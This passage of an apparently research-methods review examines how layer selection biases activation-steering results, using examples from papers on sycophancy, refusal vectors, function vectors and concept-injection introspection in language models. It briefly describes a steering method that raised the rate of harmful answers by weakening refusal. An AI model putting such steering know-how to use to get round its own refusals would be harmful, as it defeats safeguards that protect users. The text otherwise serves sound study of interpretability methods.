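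The effects also differed greatly in size. Raj's average gain on the test questions ranged from 8 points in Qwen2.5 to 17 in Llama 2. The shifts in Robbani's sweep were between 0.001 and 0.012, while the model's predictions missed the real survey answers by about 0.37 on the same scale. Replacing the person's entire identity in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of that error, so patching one layer was unlikely to move them much more.

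A steering sweep should therefore hold up as Raj's did when the effect is many standard errors, even if the search is fairly wide.

### Would the same layer win again?

An effect can survive on new data even if a different location would have won there. For religion and party, Robbani found that attention head 16 in layer 11 won in 87 of the 200 random halves. Other heads won the other 113, but the winners still scored 0.52 on new groups, so several heads were probably about equally good. For race and religion, no head won more than 22 times.

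This instability matters little if a researcher only wants to steer a model, because any of the nearly tied layers would work, but much more if the researcher claims that a behaviour depends on one particular layer.

Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested how much the choice of layer depends on the wording of the training questions. They built steering vectors for six personas (such as conscientious or religious) in five models, using 800 yes-or-no questions per persona. They chose layers with LayerNavigator, which scores each layer from its activations without a steering sweep. A layer scores higher when examples of a behaviour and its opposite are further apart, and when the differences within individual pairs point in similar directions.

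The researchers then rewrote the questions in three ways, using synonyms, small spelling changes or words suggested by another language model. According to the abstract, the selected layer moved by up to 17 positions, but the full results, which average over the three kinds of rewriting, include shifts of 20 and 21.

Most shifts were much smaller. In the study's 120 combinations of model, persona and vector type, the selected layer moved by five positions or fewer in 73 and by ten or more in 27. Of those 27, 16 used principal component analysis, which takes the direction along which the activations vary most. For difference-of-means vectors, the largest average shift was 11 layers.

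Even moderate shifts can change which layers look promising. With difference-of-means vectors in Llama 3.2 3B, none of the top three layers before rewriting remained in the top three afterward for four of the six personas.

A new sample of ordinary questions would probably change the choice of layer less than the rewritten questions did. An algorithm picked each rewrite to lower the probability of the target answer when the model was steered at the original layer. Other layers could therefore look better on the rewritten questions even if they were no better on ordinary ones.

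This may explain an odd result in Qwen3 14B. With a difference-of-means vector for the religious persona, LayerNavigator's choice moved by only 0.7 layers on average. Le and Le also steered at every layer to find the best one, and its distance from LayerNavigator's choice grew from 1 layer to 8.7. So the best layer must have moved by at least 7 layers. If steering hardly works at any layer on the rewritten questions, noise could also cause a shift that large.

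The study therefore shows that the selected layer can depend on the questions' wording, but it doesn't show how often ordinary sampling would change the selection. A researcher could measure that by repeating the selection on random subsets of the questions, as Robbani did with groups.

### New random seeds are not new data

Researchers sometimes check a winning layer by running it again with new random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in an experiment, such as which token the model samples or which examples the method uses. Repeating the winner with new seeds shows how much those choices matter, but it does not undo the selection. The measured effect of a layer has three parts:

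measured effect = true effect + luck of the questions + luck of the seed

A sweep tends to pick layers whose scores were raised by chance, through both the random seeds and the choice of questions. If the experimenter reruns the winning layer with new seeds but the same questions, only the luck from the seeds is redrawn, and the luck from the questions stays in the result.

In the running example, suppose the choice of questions contributes 4 points of noise and the seed contributes 3, for a total standard error of √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. If steering has no effect and the noise is independent across the 32 layers, the winning layer will show an apparent effect of about 10.3 points on average. The questions account for 16/25 of the variance, so about 6.6 of those points come from the questions and the other 3.7 from the seed.

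If the experimenter reruns the winning layer on the same questions with five new seeds, the average will fall to about 6.6 points. The 95% confidence interval across the five seeds will run from roughly 3 to 10 points, so steering will seem to have a reliable effect when it has none. More seeds will narrow the interval around 6.6, even though the expected effect on new questions is zero.

Guérand and Nguyen (2026), in *Topological Steering*, relied on repeated seeds in this way. Their method clusters a model's activations on harmful prompts and builds a refusal vector from the clusters. They scored each vector by how well it separates held-out harmful and harmless prompts, and reported the gain over a difference-of-means vector.

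Those held-out prompts also chose the layer. In a comparison of six models, Guérand and Nguyen tried layers 8 to 20 in each, picked the layer with the largest gain on the held-out prompts and reported that same gain. All six gains were positive, which they interpret as evidence that the method works across models. But if the new vectors were no better than the old ones and the noise were independent, at least one of 13 layers would show a positive gain with probability

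1 − 0.5¹³ ≈ 99.99%

Correlation between layers would lower this probability, but a winning layer with a positive gain would still be weak evidence. Five of the six gains were between 0.001 and 0.018, compared with baseline scores of about 1.95 to 1.98. Gemma's score rose from 0.50 to 1.25, which is much harder to attribute to the choice of layer.

For their main experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, they ran a larger search. They tried many random combinations of layer and other settings, ranked them by the same held-out gain, and refined the best ones. They then ran the leading candidates with new seeds and dropped those whose average gain was too low. From the rest, they chose a configuration that steers at layer 15, because it most increased the rate of harmful answers according to two judge models.

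With five seeds, this configuration had gains between 0.0075 and 0.0127, with a mean of 0.0092 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.0065 to 0.0119. The interval shows that the result does not depend on one lucky seed. But every run used the same configuration and held-out prompts, so the interval cannot show how much of the 0.0092 came from using those prompts to choose the layer and other settings. Guérand and Nguyen had also used this stage to eliminate weaker candidates, so the seeds were not entirely fresh. The paper lists its best gain as 0.0127, which came from the highest-scoring of the five seeds.

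The behavioural results have a similar problem, because the judge scores used to pick the winning layer are also the ones the paper reports. The number of harmful answers to the 104 prompts rose from 53 to 72 according to one judge and from 1 to 3 according to the other. The increase of 19 is probably too large to come from selection alone, though selection may have inflated it. The increase of 2 could easily be noise.

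Repeating an experiment helps if each repeat includes the choice of layer. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared steering vectors built from different parts of the text, and randomly split its questions into validation and test sets five times. For each split, it used only the validation questions to choose the layer to read activations from, the layer to steer and the steering strength, then measured the result on the test questions.

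Vectors from the last token of the prompt beat vectors averaged over the answer by 20 percentage points in a Llama model (95% interval 15 to 25) and by 29 in a Qwen model (22 to 35). Each of the five splits involved a new choice of layers, so these intervals reflect some of the uncertainty in that choice, which Guérand and Nguyen's interval leaves out. But the splits draw on the same pool of questions, so they provide less evidence than five new sets of questions would.

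## Unequal searches in comparisons of methods, controls and models

Measuring a chosen layer's effect on new questions removes selection inflation, but comparing two such effects can still mislead. Suppose steering methods A and B each raise sycophancy by 12 points at their best layer, which is layer 14 for A and layer 20 for B, and by only 5 points at the other method's best layer. An experimenter who runs both methods at layer 14 will find A 7 points better, while one who runs both at layer 20 will find B 7 points better. Both measurements are accurate, so testing more questions would make each experimenter more confident without resolving the disagreement.

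Trying more settings for one side of a comparison makes it more likely that this side scores high by luck, and also that the experimenter finds a setting that works better. Testing the chosen settings on new questions removes only the effect of luck. If an experimenter tries 32 layers for one method and a single default layer for the other, part of the difference on new questions still comes from the unequal search.

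### A new method against a baseline

The problem is familiar from research on tuning machine-learning systems. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) credits Bergstra and Bengio (2012) with showing that a search method's apparent advantage depends on how much computing each method gets. Nominally equal budgets may also differ in practice. *Winning by Peeking* gave three systems the same time budget. The budget was a hard limit for two of them, but the paper's own system used it only to decide whether to start another round, so it could run over.

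Steering methods don't always have matching settings either. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), four methods that add a vector use the same 11 strengths, each a fraction of the residual stream's norm. The other baselines rotate the activation or move it part of the way towards an edited version, so the researchers varied an angle or a mixing weight instead. Even testing the same number of values for each method would not guarantee an equal search, because one grid may cover its method's useful range better than another.

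Layers are easier to match, and some studies do match them. For their fixed-layer baseline, Gadgil and colleagues swept every layer separately for each behaviour and kept the one with the largest average effect. A badly placed baseline therefore doesn't explain their gains from predicting a layer for each prompt.

The bias can also disadvantage the new method. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) compares a new way of training steering vectors with CAA, the difference-of-means method. For Mistral 7B, the researchers swept CAA over the layers with 50 questions and used its best layer, 13, for both methods. If the new method performs better at that layer, the comparison probably understates its advantage. For Llama 2 7B, they used layer 15 and attributed that choice to the original CAA sweep, but Panickssery and colleagues report a peak at layer 13, so the baseline may have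 been slightly away from its best layer.

Matching one setting across methods can make it easy to miss a mismatch in another. Im and Li gave all four of their methods an equal search over strengths, but tested them all at a layer chosen for only one, the difference of means.

Bajwa and Poesio disclosed a similar choice in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (October 2026). They compared three ways of finding a steering vector in Llama 3.1 8B: the difference of means, logistic regression, which finds the direction that best separates examples with and without a behaviour, and a version of logistic regression that also learns how much weight to give each token. To make strengths comparable, they scaled the vectors so that a strength of 1 moved the average activation without the behaviour exactly onto the average with it.

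To measure steering, they showed the model a transcript without the behaviour, asked whether the behaviour was present, and calculated the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". Calling this difference D, the effect is

(D with steering − D without steering) / (D for transcripts with the behaviour − D without steering)

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the steered transcript looks to the model like one that shows the behaviour. They calculated this effect at every layer for the difference-of-means vector only. They then steered all three methods at the block of five layers where its total effect was largest. This was layers 11 to 15 for deception, and layers 6 to 10 for both sycophancy and high-stakes awareness, which is whether the model recognises that a situation has serious consequences.

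Bajwa and Poesio call this a "mild bias" towards the difference of means. It makes their results harder to interpret for deception and high-stakes awareness, where the difference of means steered best. On real conversations about high-stakes situations, the difference of means had an effect of 1.34 at strength 2, compared with 0.68 for the token-weighting method and 0.32 for ordinary logistic regression. These gaps are large, but nobody knows how the other two methods would have done at their own best blocks, so "mild" is a guess. Finding out would have taken 96 single-layer runs per behaviour instead of 32, plus retraining the token-weighting method at every layer.

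For sycophancy, the token-weighting method steered best even though the layers had been chosen for the difference of means, so the choice of layers can't have produced its win. The steering strength may have contributed. Bajwa and Poesio chose the five-layer block by steering one layer at a time, but steered all five together in the comparison. On maths questions, text steered with the difference-of-means vector scored 9.21 out of 10 for coherence at strength 0.5 but only 4.17 at strength 1, which suggests that strength 1 was too much when applied to five layers. Bajwa and Poesio suggest another reason for the win. Sycophantic and candid replies in their data differ mainly in the last word, they argue, so averaging over the whole reply dilutes the difference.

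### A random vector at the winning layer

Researchers often use random vectors of the same length as a control. If they chose the layer because the real vector worked best there, they have searched for the real vector but not for the random ones. A small invented case with four layers and four random vectors shows the difference. The numbers are changes in sycophancy, in percentage points:

| Vector | Layer 8 | Layer 14 | Layer 20 | Layer 26 | Best layer |
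|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 4 | **12** | 6 | 1 | **12** |
| Random 1 | −3 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Random 2 | 7 | −4 | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Random 3 | 0 | 5 | −6 | 3 | 5 |
| Random 4 | 10 | −1 | 4 | −2 | 10 |

The four random vectors average 9 points when each is tested at its own best layer, and one reaches 13. An experimenter who tested them only at layer 14 would miss this. There they average 0.5 points and none exceeds 5, so the sycophancy vector looks exceptional.

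In the running example, the 12-point effect at layer 14 passes the 8-point threshold for a single layer. But it falls short of the threshold for the best of all 32 layers, which is about 15 points if the noise is independent across layers. A random vector that does nothing would exceed 15 points at its best layer about 5% of the time.

Testing on new questions doesn't fully solve this, because random vectors can have real effects that differ between layers. Suppose these effects average zero but vary across layers with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 32 layers would then have a real effect of about 3 × 2.07 ≈ 6 points, however many questions the experimenter asked. An experimenter who tested random vectors only at the searched vector's best layer would attribute to that vector's meaning a gain that a search could find for almost any vector. This matters less for effects as large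 as Raj's, although Raj also tested random vectors only at the layers chosen for the real ones.

### Three families of null directions

The kind of null direction matters as well as where the experimenter tests it. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested a difference-of-means vector meant to reduce sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3 14B, using 128 questions. They adjusted the strength of every vector, real or null, until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by nearly the same amount. Because they never used the behaviour scores to set a strength, no vector could gain from better tuning. They then compared the real vector with 320 null directions from each of three families:

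| Family | How they built each direction | What beating it rules out | Top 5% of null effects start at | Nulls that matched or beat the real effect of 4.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Drew it at random from the whole activation space | Almost any direction with this much side effect would do | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| PCA subspace | Drew it at random from the eight directions along which activations vary most | Any direction the model uses heavily would do | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
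| Sign-randomised | Randomly swapped the positive and negative examples within pairs, then averaged again | The same examples would do without consistent labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

Each effect is the change in a logit difference, the desired answer's logit minus its alternative's. Beating the isotropic family is the weakest result, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given vector. This control therefore only compares the real vector with unrelated ones. Even so, the isotropic directions produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average, so effects should not be judged against zero.

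With N pairs, a sign-randomised direction is

v = (1/N) Σ εᵢ(aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. This keeps the examples and the method of construction but removes the consistent link to the behaviour. After correcting for the three families, the real vector's average effect beat the isotropic and PCA directions at the 1% level that Luo and colleagues had set in advance (p = 0.009 for both), but not the sign-randomised ones (p = 0.016).

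Swapping signs often leaves a direction close to the original or its reverse, which makes that failure less damaging. Luo and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. A quarter of the sign-randomised directions had a similarity above 0.5 to the real vector, and all four that beat it closely resembled it, with similarities above 0.80. Reversing the real vector changed the effect from 4.23 to −3.90, so its direction mattered.

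Luo and colleagues also required the vector to beat the nulls on the questions where it worked worst, and it failed this test against all three families of nulls. To check that a vector could pass the whole audit, they ran a similar audit on vectors meant to make a model continue English text in French, and these passed in both models they tried.

Luo and colleagues tested every null direction at the same layer as the real vector, so none of the three families accounts for a search over layers. This control is fair when the layer is fixed in advance. In the audit of the French vectors, they chose each model's layer without steering, based on how consistently the training pairs pointed in the same direction, so the choice did not favour the real vector's measured effect. If a researcher instead picks the layer with the largest steering effect, every null direction needs the same search.

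### Different layers for different models

Comparisons between models raise the same problem, because the experimenter has to choose a layer in each one. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked five models to explain everyday tasks while steering them towards an unrelated topic, such as body positions during an explanation of probability. A judge model looked for explicit restarts such as "wait, that's not right" and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. The main measure is the share of all responses in which the model restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first.

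| Model | Steered layer | Relative depth | Layers remaining | Successful restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 of 80 | 0.41 | 47 | 3.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 of 46 | 0.48 | 24 | Under 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 of 32 | 0.59 | 13 | Under 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 of 26 | 0.62 | 10 | Under 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 of 42 | 0.62 | 16 | Under 1% |

The researchers aimed for a relative depth of about 0.6 and came close in the three smallest models. They could not match that depth in Gemma 2 27B because sparse autoencoders for it existed only at layers 10, 22 and 34. They chose layer 22 over layer 34 because it showed higher resistance. In the 70B model, they chose layer 33 over layer 50 because it gave clearer results.

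Gemma 2 27B is one of the models with little resistance, so choosing its more resistant layer raised its rate and narrowed the gap to the 70B model. Choosing the clearer layer in the 70B model probably widened the gap.

Luck in the choice of layer is unlikely to explain the gap. The 3.8% comes from 4,877 responses, which gives a standard error of about 0.3 points if the responses are independent. Even if the researchers had picked the best of 80 equally good layers, the rate would be only about 0.7 points too high on average. The true standard error is somewhat larger, because the responses share 38 prompts and many steering vectors. However, McKenzie and colleagues later found a rate of 5.0% in 239 responses to 20 new prompts. With steering vectors built from Wikipedia articles instead of an autoencoder, the rate was 3.6% in 278 responses (95% interval 2.0% to 6.5%).

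Both checks kept layer 33, so neither tested whether the smaller models would also resist more if steered earlier. They might, since the researchers' explanation for layer 33 is that an earlier push leaves more layers to correct it, and Gemma 2 27B also showed more resistance at the earlier of its two layers. Yet they steered the three smallest models about 60% of the way through, with only 10 to 16 layers remaining. Gemma 2 27B, steered at a relative depth of 0.48, is the fairest comparison with the 70B model, and its resistance still stayed below 1%. But it comes from a different family and had half as many layers left after the steered one.

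A smaller model's rate would have to rise about fourfold or more to match the 70B model's. Settings alone could plausibly produce a change that large. In most experiments, the researchers adjusted the steering strength separately for each vector. When they used one strength for all vectors in the 70B model, its rate of successful restarts peaked at 1.0%. This figure is imprecise because it comes from only about 226 responses, but it is close to the level that separates the smaller models from the 70B model.

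McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that choosing layer 33 may have introduced bias. They defend the choice by noting that few autoencoders were available for models of this size, and that they fixed the layer before their main ablation experiments, in which they switched off features linked to self-correction. Fixing the layer first protects the ablation results, since both the normal and the ablated runs used layer 33, but it gives less protection to the comparison between models. They describe the choice of layer 22 in Gemma 2 27B as giving each model its most favourable conditions, but they report trying alternative layers only for the two largest models.

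There is therefore good evidence that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes resists steering at layer 33, but weaker evidence that the smaller models rarely resist at any layer. McKenzie and colleagues don't attribute the difference to size, and say they can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. Steering the 8B Llama model at layer 13, a relative depth of 0.41, would take little compute and begin to test whether the choice of layer explains part of the difference.

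### Declaring failure after too small a search

A search that is too small can also make steering seem to fail when it would have worked at other settings. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with function vectors. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding it to the residual stream should make the model perform the task without any examples. The paper tested 36 models on 11 tasks and compared each model's steered accuracy with its accuracy when given five examples.

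They tried every layer in each model. With the default strength and numbers of heads, the best result reached 90% of the five-example accuracy in 20% of the model-task combinations. Searching over eight numbers of heads and eight strengths as well raised that share to 52%, but it also increased the number of settings in a 32-layer model from 64 to 2,048. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector for naming capitals had little effect until it included 128 heads, so a researcher who used the default of 2 or 16 heads would have seen it fail at every layer.

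Part of the increase from 20% to 52% is probably luck. Da Silva and colleagues took the best result on the same 50 test questions per task that they used for the search, and with 50 questions an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. But inflated best results make the methods look more reliable, which biases the study against its main conclusion that they are unreliable across models. Even after the full search, 24% of the combinations didn't reach half of the five-example accuracy, and some models did not respond well at any layer.

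A wide search makes a negative result more convincing if each measurement is precise enough. Suppose a sweep finds a best effect of 6 points, with a standard error of 5 points for each measurement. A layer with a true effect of 15 points would have a measured effect of 6 or less only about 4% of the time, so the sweep is good evidence that no tested layer has an effect that large. It is poor evidence against an effect of 5 points, and no evidence about layers or strengths outside the search.

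Shortcuts that avoid a full sweep can produce false negatives. When Hundia and colleagues built vectors from the last token of free-text answers, their d′ score often identified the wrong part of the network. For corrigibility, hallucination and sycophancy in a Qwen model, layers 24 to 30 ranked highest, but steering worked best at layers 14 to 18. Someone who tested only the top-ranked layer could have concluded that these behaviours barely respond to steering.

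Tan and colleagues used one fixed layer per model for 40 datasets and found many behaviours that steering hardly changed, a result that a poor choice of layer could have explained. They repeated the layer sweep on the datasets with the weakest results, and the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. They also varied the range of strengths, which had little effect on the overall pattern. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the Tan paper, concludes that many behaviours are unsteerable "even when sweeping across all layers and strengths".

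This is much better evidence of failure than a test of one layer at one strength, but it applies only to difference-of-means vectors and two-choice questions. Tan and colleagues also describe separate checks of layers and strengths rather than a search over every combination. A weak average can hide strong effects that cancel out. In several of their datasets, steering pushed the answers to almost half of the questions in the wrong direction. Some of those questions might respond properly at another layer, as some prompts did when Gadgil and colleagues predicted a layer for each one.

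## A dispute over layer choice in experiments on model introspection

Researchers openly argued over layer choice in experiments on introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal states. A critic suggested that a striking result depended on hand-picked layers, and both sides ran new experiments in response.

### Asking a model about an injected thought

A model can talk fluently about its thoughts without having access to them, because its training text is full of people describing their own thoughts. The Anthropic study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested for such access with a method called concept injection. The experimenter steers the model with the vector for a concept such as "bread", asks whether it notices an injected thought, and checks the answer against the injected concept.

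Lindsey built vectors for 50 words. Each vector is the model's activation just before it answers "Tell me about {word}", minus the average activation for 100 other words. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts and would do so in half the trials. A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injected thought and then named the right concept.

Lindsey chose the layer with a sweep, testing evenly spaced layers in each Claude model at four injection strengths, with 50 trials per combination. In Claude Opus 4.1, the success rate peaked at roughly 20%, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without injection, Anthropic's publicly released models never claimed to detect a thought.

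The 20% figure is probably a little too high, because it is the best of many results, each with a standard error of about 6 points. But luck can't have created the effect, because a model that never names the injected word would score zero no matter how many layers were searched. Lindsey also compared models at their own best layers and strengths, rather than testing one model at a layer chosen for another.

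The best layer depended on the task. When Opus 4.1 had to name an injected word while also repeating a sentence it was reading, the layer two-thirds of the way through the network worked best. In another test, Lindsey inserted a random word into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. Injecting that word's vector beforehand made the model more likely to answer yes, but this worked best just over halfway through the network and did not work at the two-thirds layer.

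Steering might also make a model say yes to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in "yes" answers.

### Vogel's experiment on a smaller model

*Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (Vogel, December 2025) tried concept injection on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. Vogel steered layers 21 to 42 together, at a strength of 20, but only while the model processed the first message and a fixed reply. Vogel then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection. Information about the injection could reach the model's answers only through its key-value cache, which stores results from earlier tokens that later tokens read through attention.

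Qwen nearly always answered no, so Vogel measured the probability that its next word would be "yes". With a short prompt, injecting "cat" barely changed this probability. Vogel then added the abstract of Lindsey's study and a passage arguing that transformers can introspect. With this longer prompt, injecting "cat" raised the probability from 0.757% to 53.125%, and injecting "bread" raised it to 20.2%. On 16 control questions, the probability of "yes" stayed close to zero.

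Percentages make these results hard to compare, because a probability near zero can rise many times over and still look unchanged. The log-odds, ln(P(yes)/P(no)), avoid this problem, and they equal the difference between the two answers' logits. The last column below converts Vogel's figures for "cat":

| Question and prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
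| Detection, short prompt | 0.150% | 0.522% | 1.3 |
| Detection, informative prompt | 0.757% | 53.125% | 5.0 |
| Detection, filler text of the same length | 0.020% | 4.199% | 5.4 |
| Detection, informative prompt that misstates where the injection is | 3.296% | 22.266% | 2.1 |
| Control questions, informative prompt | 0.001% | 0.005% | About 1.6 |

If the control questions had also moved by 5.0, their probability of "yes" would have reached only about 0.15%, which would still have looked like no change. They actually moved about a third as far as the detection question, though rounding makes that figure rough. The contrast with the controls therefore remains after the conversion, but it is much smaller than 53% against 0.005%.

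Converting to log-odds also changes the apparent effect of the informative prompt. Vogel concluded that the prompt's content mattered because filler text of the same length produced a probability of only 4%. In log-odds, though, the injection had at least as large an effect with filler. The informative text mainly raised the probability before injection, so a similar effect was enough to bring it above 50%.

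### The charge of cherry-picking

The critic was Victor Godet, a physicist who had already tried to reproduce Lindsey's result in small models. In *Introspection or confusion?*, Godet varied the steering layer and strength in a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model and asked it either whether it detected an injected thought or whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3. The log-odds of "yes" rose and fell in nearly the same way for both questions. Godet argued that strong steering confuses the model and pushes the log-odds towards zero, so a firm "no" moves towards "yes" whatever the question.

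This confusion could go unnoticed in a simple check. At a strength of about 6, the Mistral model answered yes to the detection question and no to the arithmetic question, but only because one curve crossed zero slightly before the other. Godet also complained that Anthropic had described its control questions without showing the data.

Godet raised the same objection to Vogel's experiment, arguing that the injection layers looked cherry-picked and that a full sweep over layers and strengths would show the same pattern for control questions. This combines two separate points: that Vogel might have chosen the layers for their results, and that controls at one setting can't rule out confusion, however the experimenter chose that setting.

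Vogel replied that layers 21 to 42 were the middle third of the network, chosen on theoretical grounds before any results and never adjusted. But the original post calls the range "a bit haphazard", though it also cites earlier research as the inspiration.

A sweep in the post's appendix is better evidence than either description. Vogel tried all 2,016 unbroken ranges of layers from 1 to 63 to find which most increased the probability of "yes" after a "cat" injection. One of the best was 18 to 33, which raised it to 89.5%. Anyone choosing layers to get an impressive result would have used that range instead of the one that gave 53%.

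The gain extended from "cat" to "bread", which the search had not used. For "bread", the probability of "yes" rose from 20.2% at the original layers to 73.0% at the new ones, and the answers to the control questions still did not change. But ordinary steering stopped working at the new layers. When Vogel asked the model what it was thinking about, it offered to help with the user's query instead of talking about cats. Vogel gave this as the reason for keeping the original range.

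To answer the second point, Vogel ran a new sweep over layer ranges for a control question, "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" The effect on "yes" was very slight and peaked at different ranges from the effect on the detection question. Vogel also found that the confusion Godet described occurs in Qwen at a much higher strength, 500 instead of 20, where the model answered yes about half the time to both the detection and control questions.

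This directly tested Godet's prediction, but it used only one control question, and an effect that is small in percentage terms may be larger in log-odds.

### A task with the same noise for every answer

Godet's first comment had also proposed steering one half of the prompt and asking the model which half it was, rather than whether an injection had happened. Steering either half would disturb the model equally, so confusion alone could not favour the right answer.

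After the exchange, Godet built a version with five sentences. Each trial used one concept vector, injected into each sentence in turn, and the model had to give the number of the steered sentence. A confused model that always answered "3" would be right one time in five, and so would one in which a particular concept always triggered the same number.

When steered a quarter of the way through the network, many small models scored above the 20% expected by chance. The ability appeared at around a billion parameters and improved with size. Godet also swept the layers of Gemma 3 27B, with 50 predictions at each. At layer 18 of 62, the model was right 98% of the time. If it had been guessing at every layer, the best of 62 independent scores would have averaged about 33%, so choosing the best layer afterward can't explain the 98%.

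In this task, a badly chosen layer gives about 20% accuracy, the same as guessing. A researcher who searches for the best layer may still overstate the accuracy, but a general tendency to say yes doesn't help the model identify the correct location at any layer.

Godet had not expected such small models to succeed and wrote that the result "has updated me quite a bit". Vogel's post and reply had already persuaded Godet that something like introspection was going on. Godet still thought that yes-or-no detection made it hard to separate introspection from noise. No choice of layer could fix that problem, because it came from the design of the question.

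### Keeping the first layers, or taking the best

Vogel and three colleagues developed the experiment into a paper, *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026). They kept the same model, layers and strength, although they could have used the stronger range. They tested nine concepts instead of two and built each vector with ten random seeds. With the informative prompt, the average probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. That is lower than the original figure for "cat" but higher than the one for "bread", and seven of the nine concepts were new.

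They also used a wider range of control questions. Questions with obvious answers moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. Questions of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, moved by up to 8 points. Questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they moved more than the detection question. Obvious questions are the least likely to reveal confusion, so Godet's concern had some basis even at layers that nobody had chosen based on results.

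The paper's stronger evidence is an identification task. After injecting one of nine concepts and removing the vector, the researchers showed the model a shuffled, numbered list of the concepts and recorded the probability it assigned to each number. They measured success in bits of mutual information, where 0 means the answers carry no information about the injected concept and 3.17 means they identify it perfectly. With the informative prompt, the result was 1.05 bits.

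The highest figure, 1.66 bits, came from the best of 24 prompts, so selection may have inflated it. With that prompt, the signal at layer 62 pointed to "programming" in 99.9% of cases where the researchers had injected it, but never to "cats" or "bread", the two concepts in Vogel's original experiment. General confusion can't explain the successes, but they may only show that traces of the concept persist in the cache. The researchers accept that their evidence doesn't establish that the model is aware of those traces.

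In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) openly chose the best-scoring setting instead. In Gemma 3 27B, layer 37 of 62 with a strength of 4 gave the highest rate of detecting and correctly naming a concept, and they used this setting unless they stated otherwise. This is reasonable for a study of how detection works, because there is nothing to study at a layer where detection fails. The study also used 500 concepts, so luck could have had little effect on the average.

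The paper repeatedly reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but this doesn't address Godet's objection. The rate comes from trials without any injection, so it would be the same whichever layer the researchers had chosen. It shows that the model doesn't claim to detect thoughts when nobody steers it, but it doesn't measure how steering affects the model's other answers.

Macar and colleagues give a better answer by tracing how the injection affects the output. They found that features just after the injected layer respond to the disturbance and suppress later "gate" features, which support the default answer of "no". They identified this circuit by injecting at one layer, so an injection at another layer might work through a different circuit.

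Godet's task, locating the injection, worked best at a depth of 0.29, while theirs, detecting and naming it, worked best at 0.60 in the same Gemma model, so neither depth is "the introspection layer" of Gemma. Godet suggested that Lindsey's kind of test also requires the model to be willing to say that it noticed something.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) lists the injection layer and strength for each of its three models and keeps separate calibration, training, validation and test sets. Even with these settings reported, an experiment that asks a yes-or-no detection question needs a control for confusion.

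### Sweeping the control questions

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) carried out much of the search that Godet had asked for, in much larger models. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B at 15 layers and five strengths, for 61,575 trials. Among answers clear enough to score, the detection rate ranged from 3.6% at layer 80 to 53.9% at layer 30.

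They asked 20 factual control questions at the same layers and strengths, using the ten concepts that the model had detected most often. A general bias towards "yes" was likely to show up under these conditions, but the answers to most questions hardly changed. Among the questions that the model normally answered "no", steering had the largest effect on Vogel's question about fruit, where "yes" reached 22.7%. Judging by this other Qwen model, Vogel had therefore picked a fairly demanding control.

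Controls that resembled the detection question gave different results from the factual questions. Lederman and Mahowald showed the model a conversation with another model and asked whether a researcher had injected a thought into that other model. The model had no evidence either way, yet at many layers it answered yes about as often as when asked about itself. A high detection rate at those layers can't count as introspection, even though the factual questions would not have revealed the problem.

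They therefore concentrated on layers where such answers about the other model stayed rare. Even there, the model made some odd claims. At layer 30 and a strength of 6, it said in 29% of clear answers that it could feel its hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Claims to detect an injected thought were more common than either.

At some layers, the model answered "yes" more often about itself than about another model, and an earlier version of the paper took this gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. Lederman and Mahowald later noticed that the question about another model used a much longer prompt, a difference that comparing the two questions layer by layer could not reveal. When they asked the model about itself in a prompt of similar length, its detection rate at early layers also fell. With a short prompt about another model,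 "yes" answers rose sharply, though often not to the level of answers about itself.

Agastya Sridharan used another kind of sweep, first in Qwen models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For each concept, layer and strength, Sridharan calculated

score = change in log-odds on the detection question − change in log-odds on factual questions

A positive score means that steering pushed the detection question further towards "yes". The average over all layers and strengths was negative in every model:

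| Model | Depth of the highest score | Average score | Concepts with a positive average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28% | −0.52 | 18 of 50 |
| 14B | 55% | −0.35 | 19 of 50 |
| 32B | 14% | −2.83 | 0 of 50 |

The scattered peaks are evidence against a fixed depth at which all models introspect. But noise would also scatter the peaks if steering had no special effect on the detection question at any layer.

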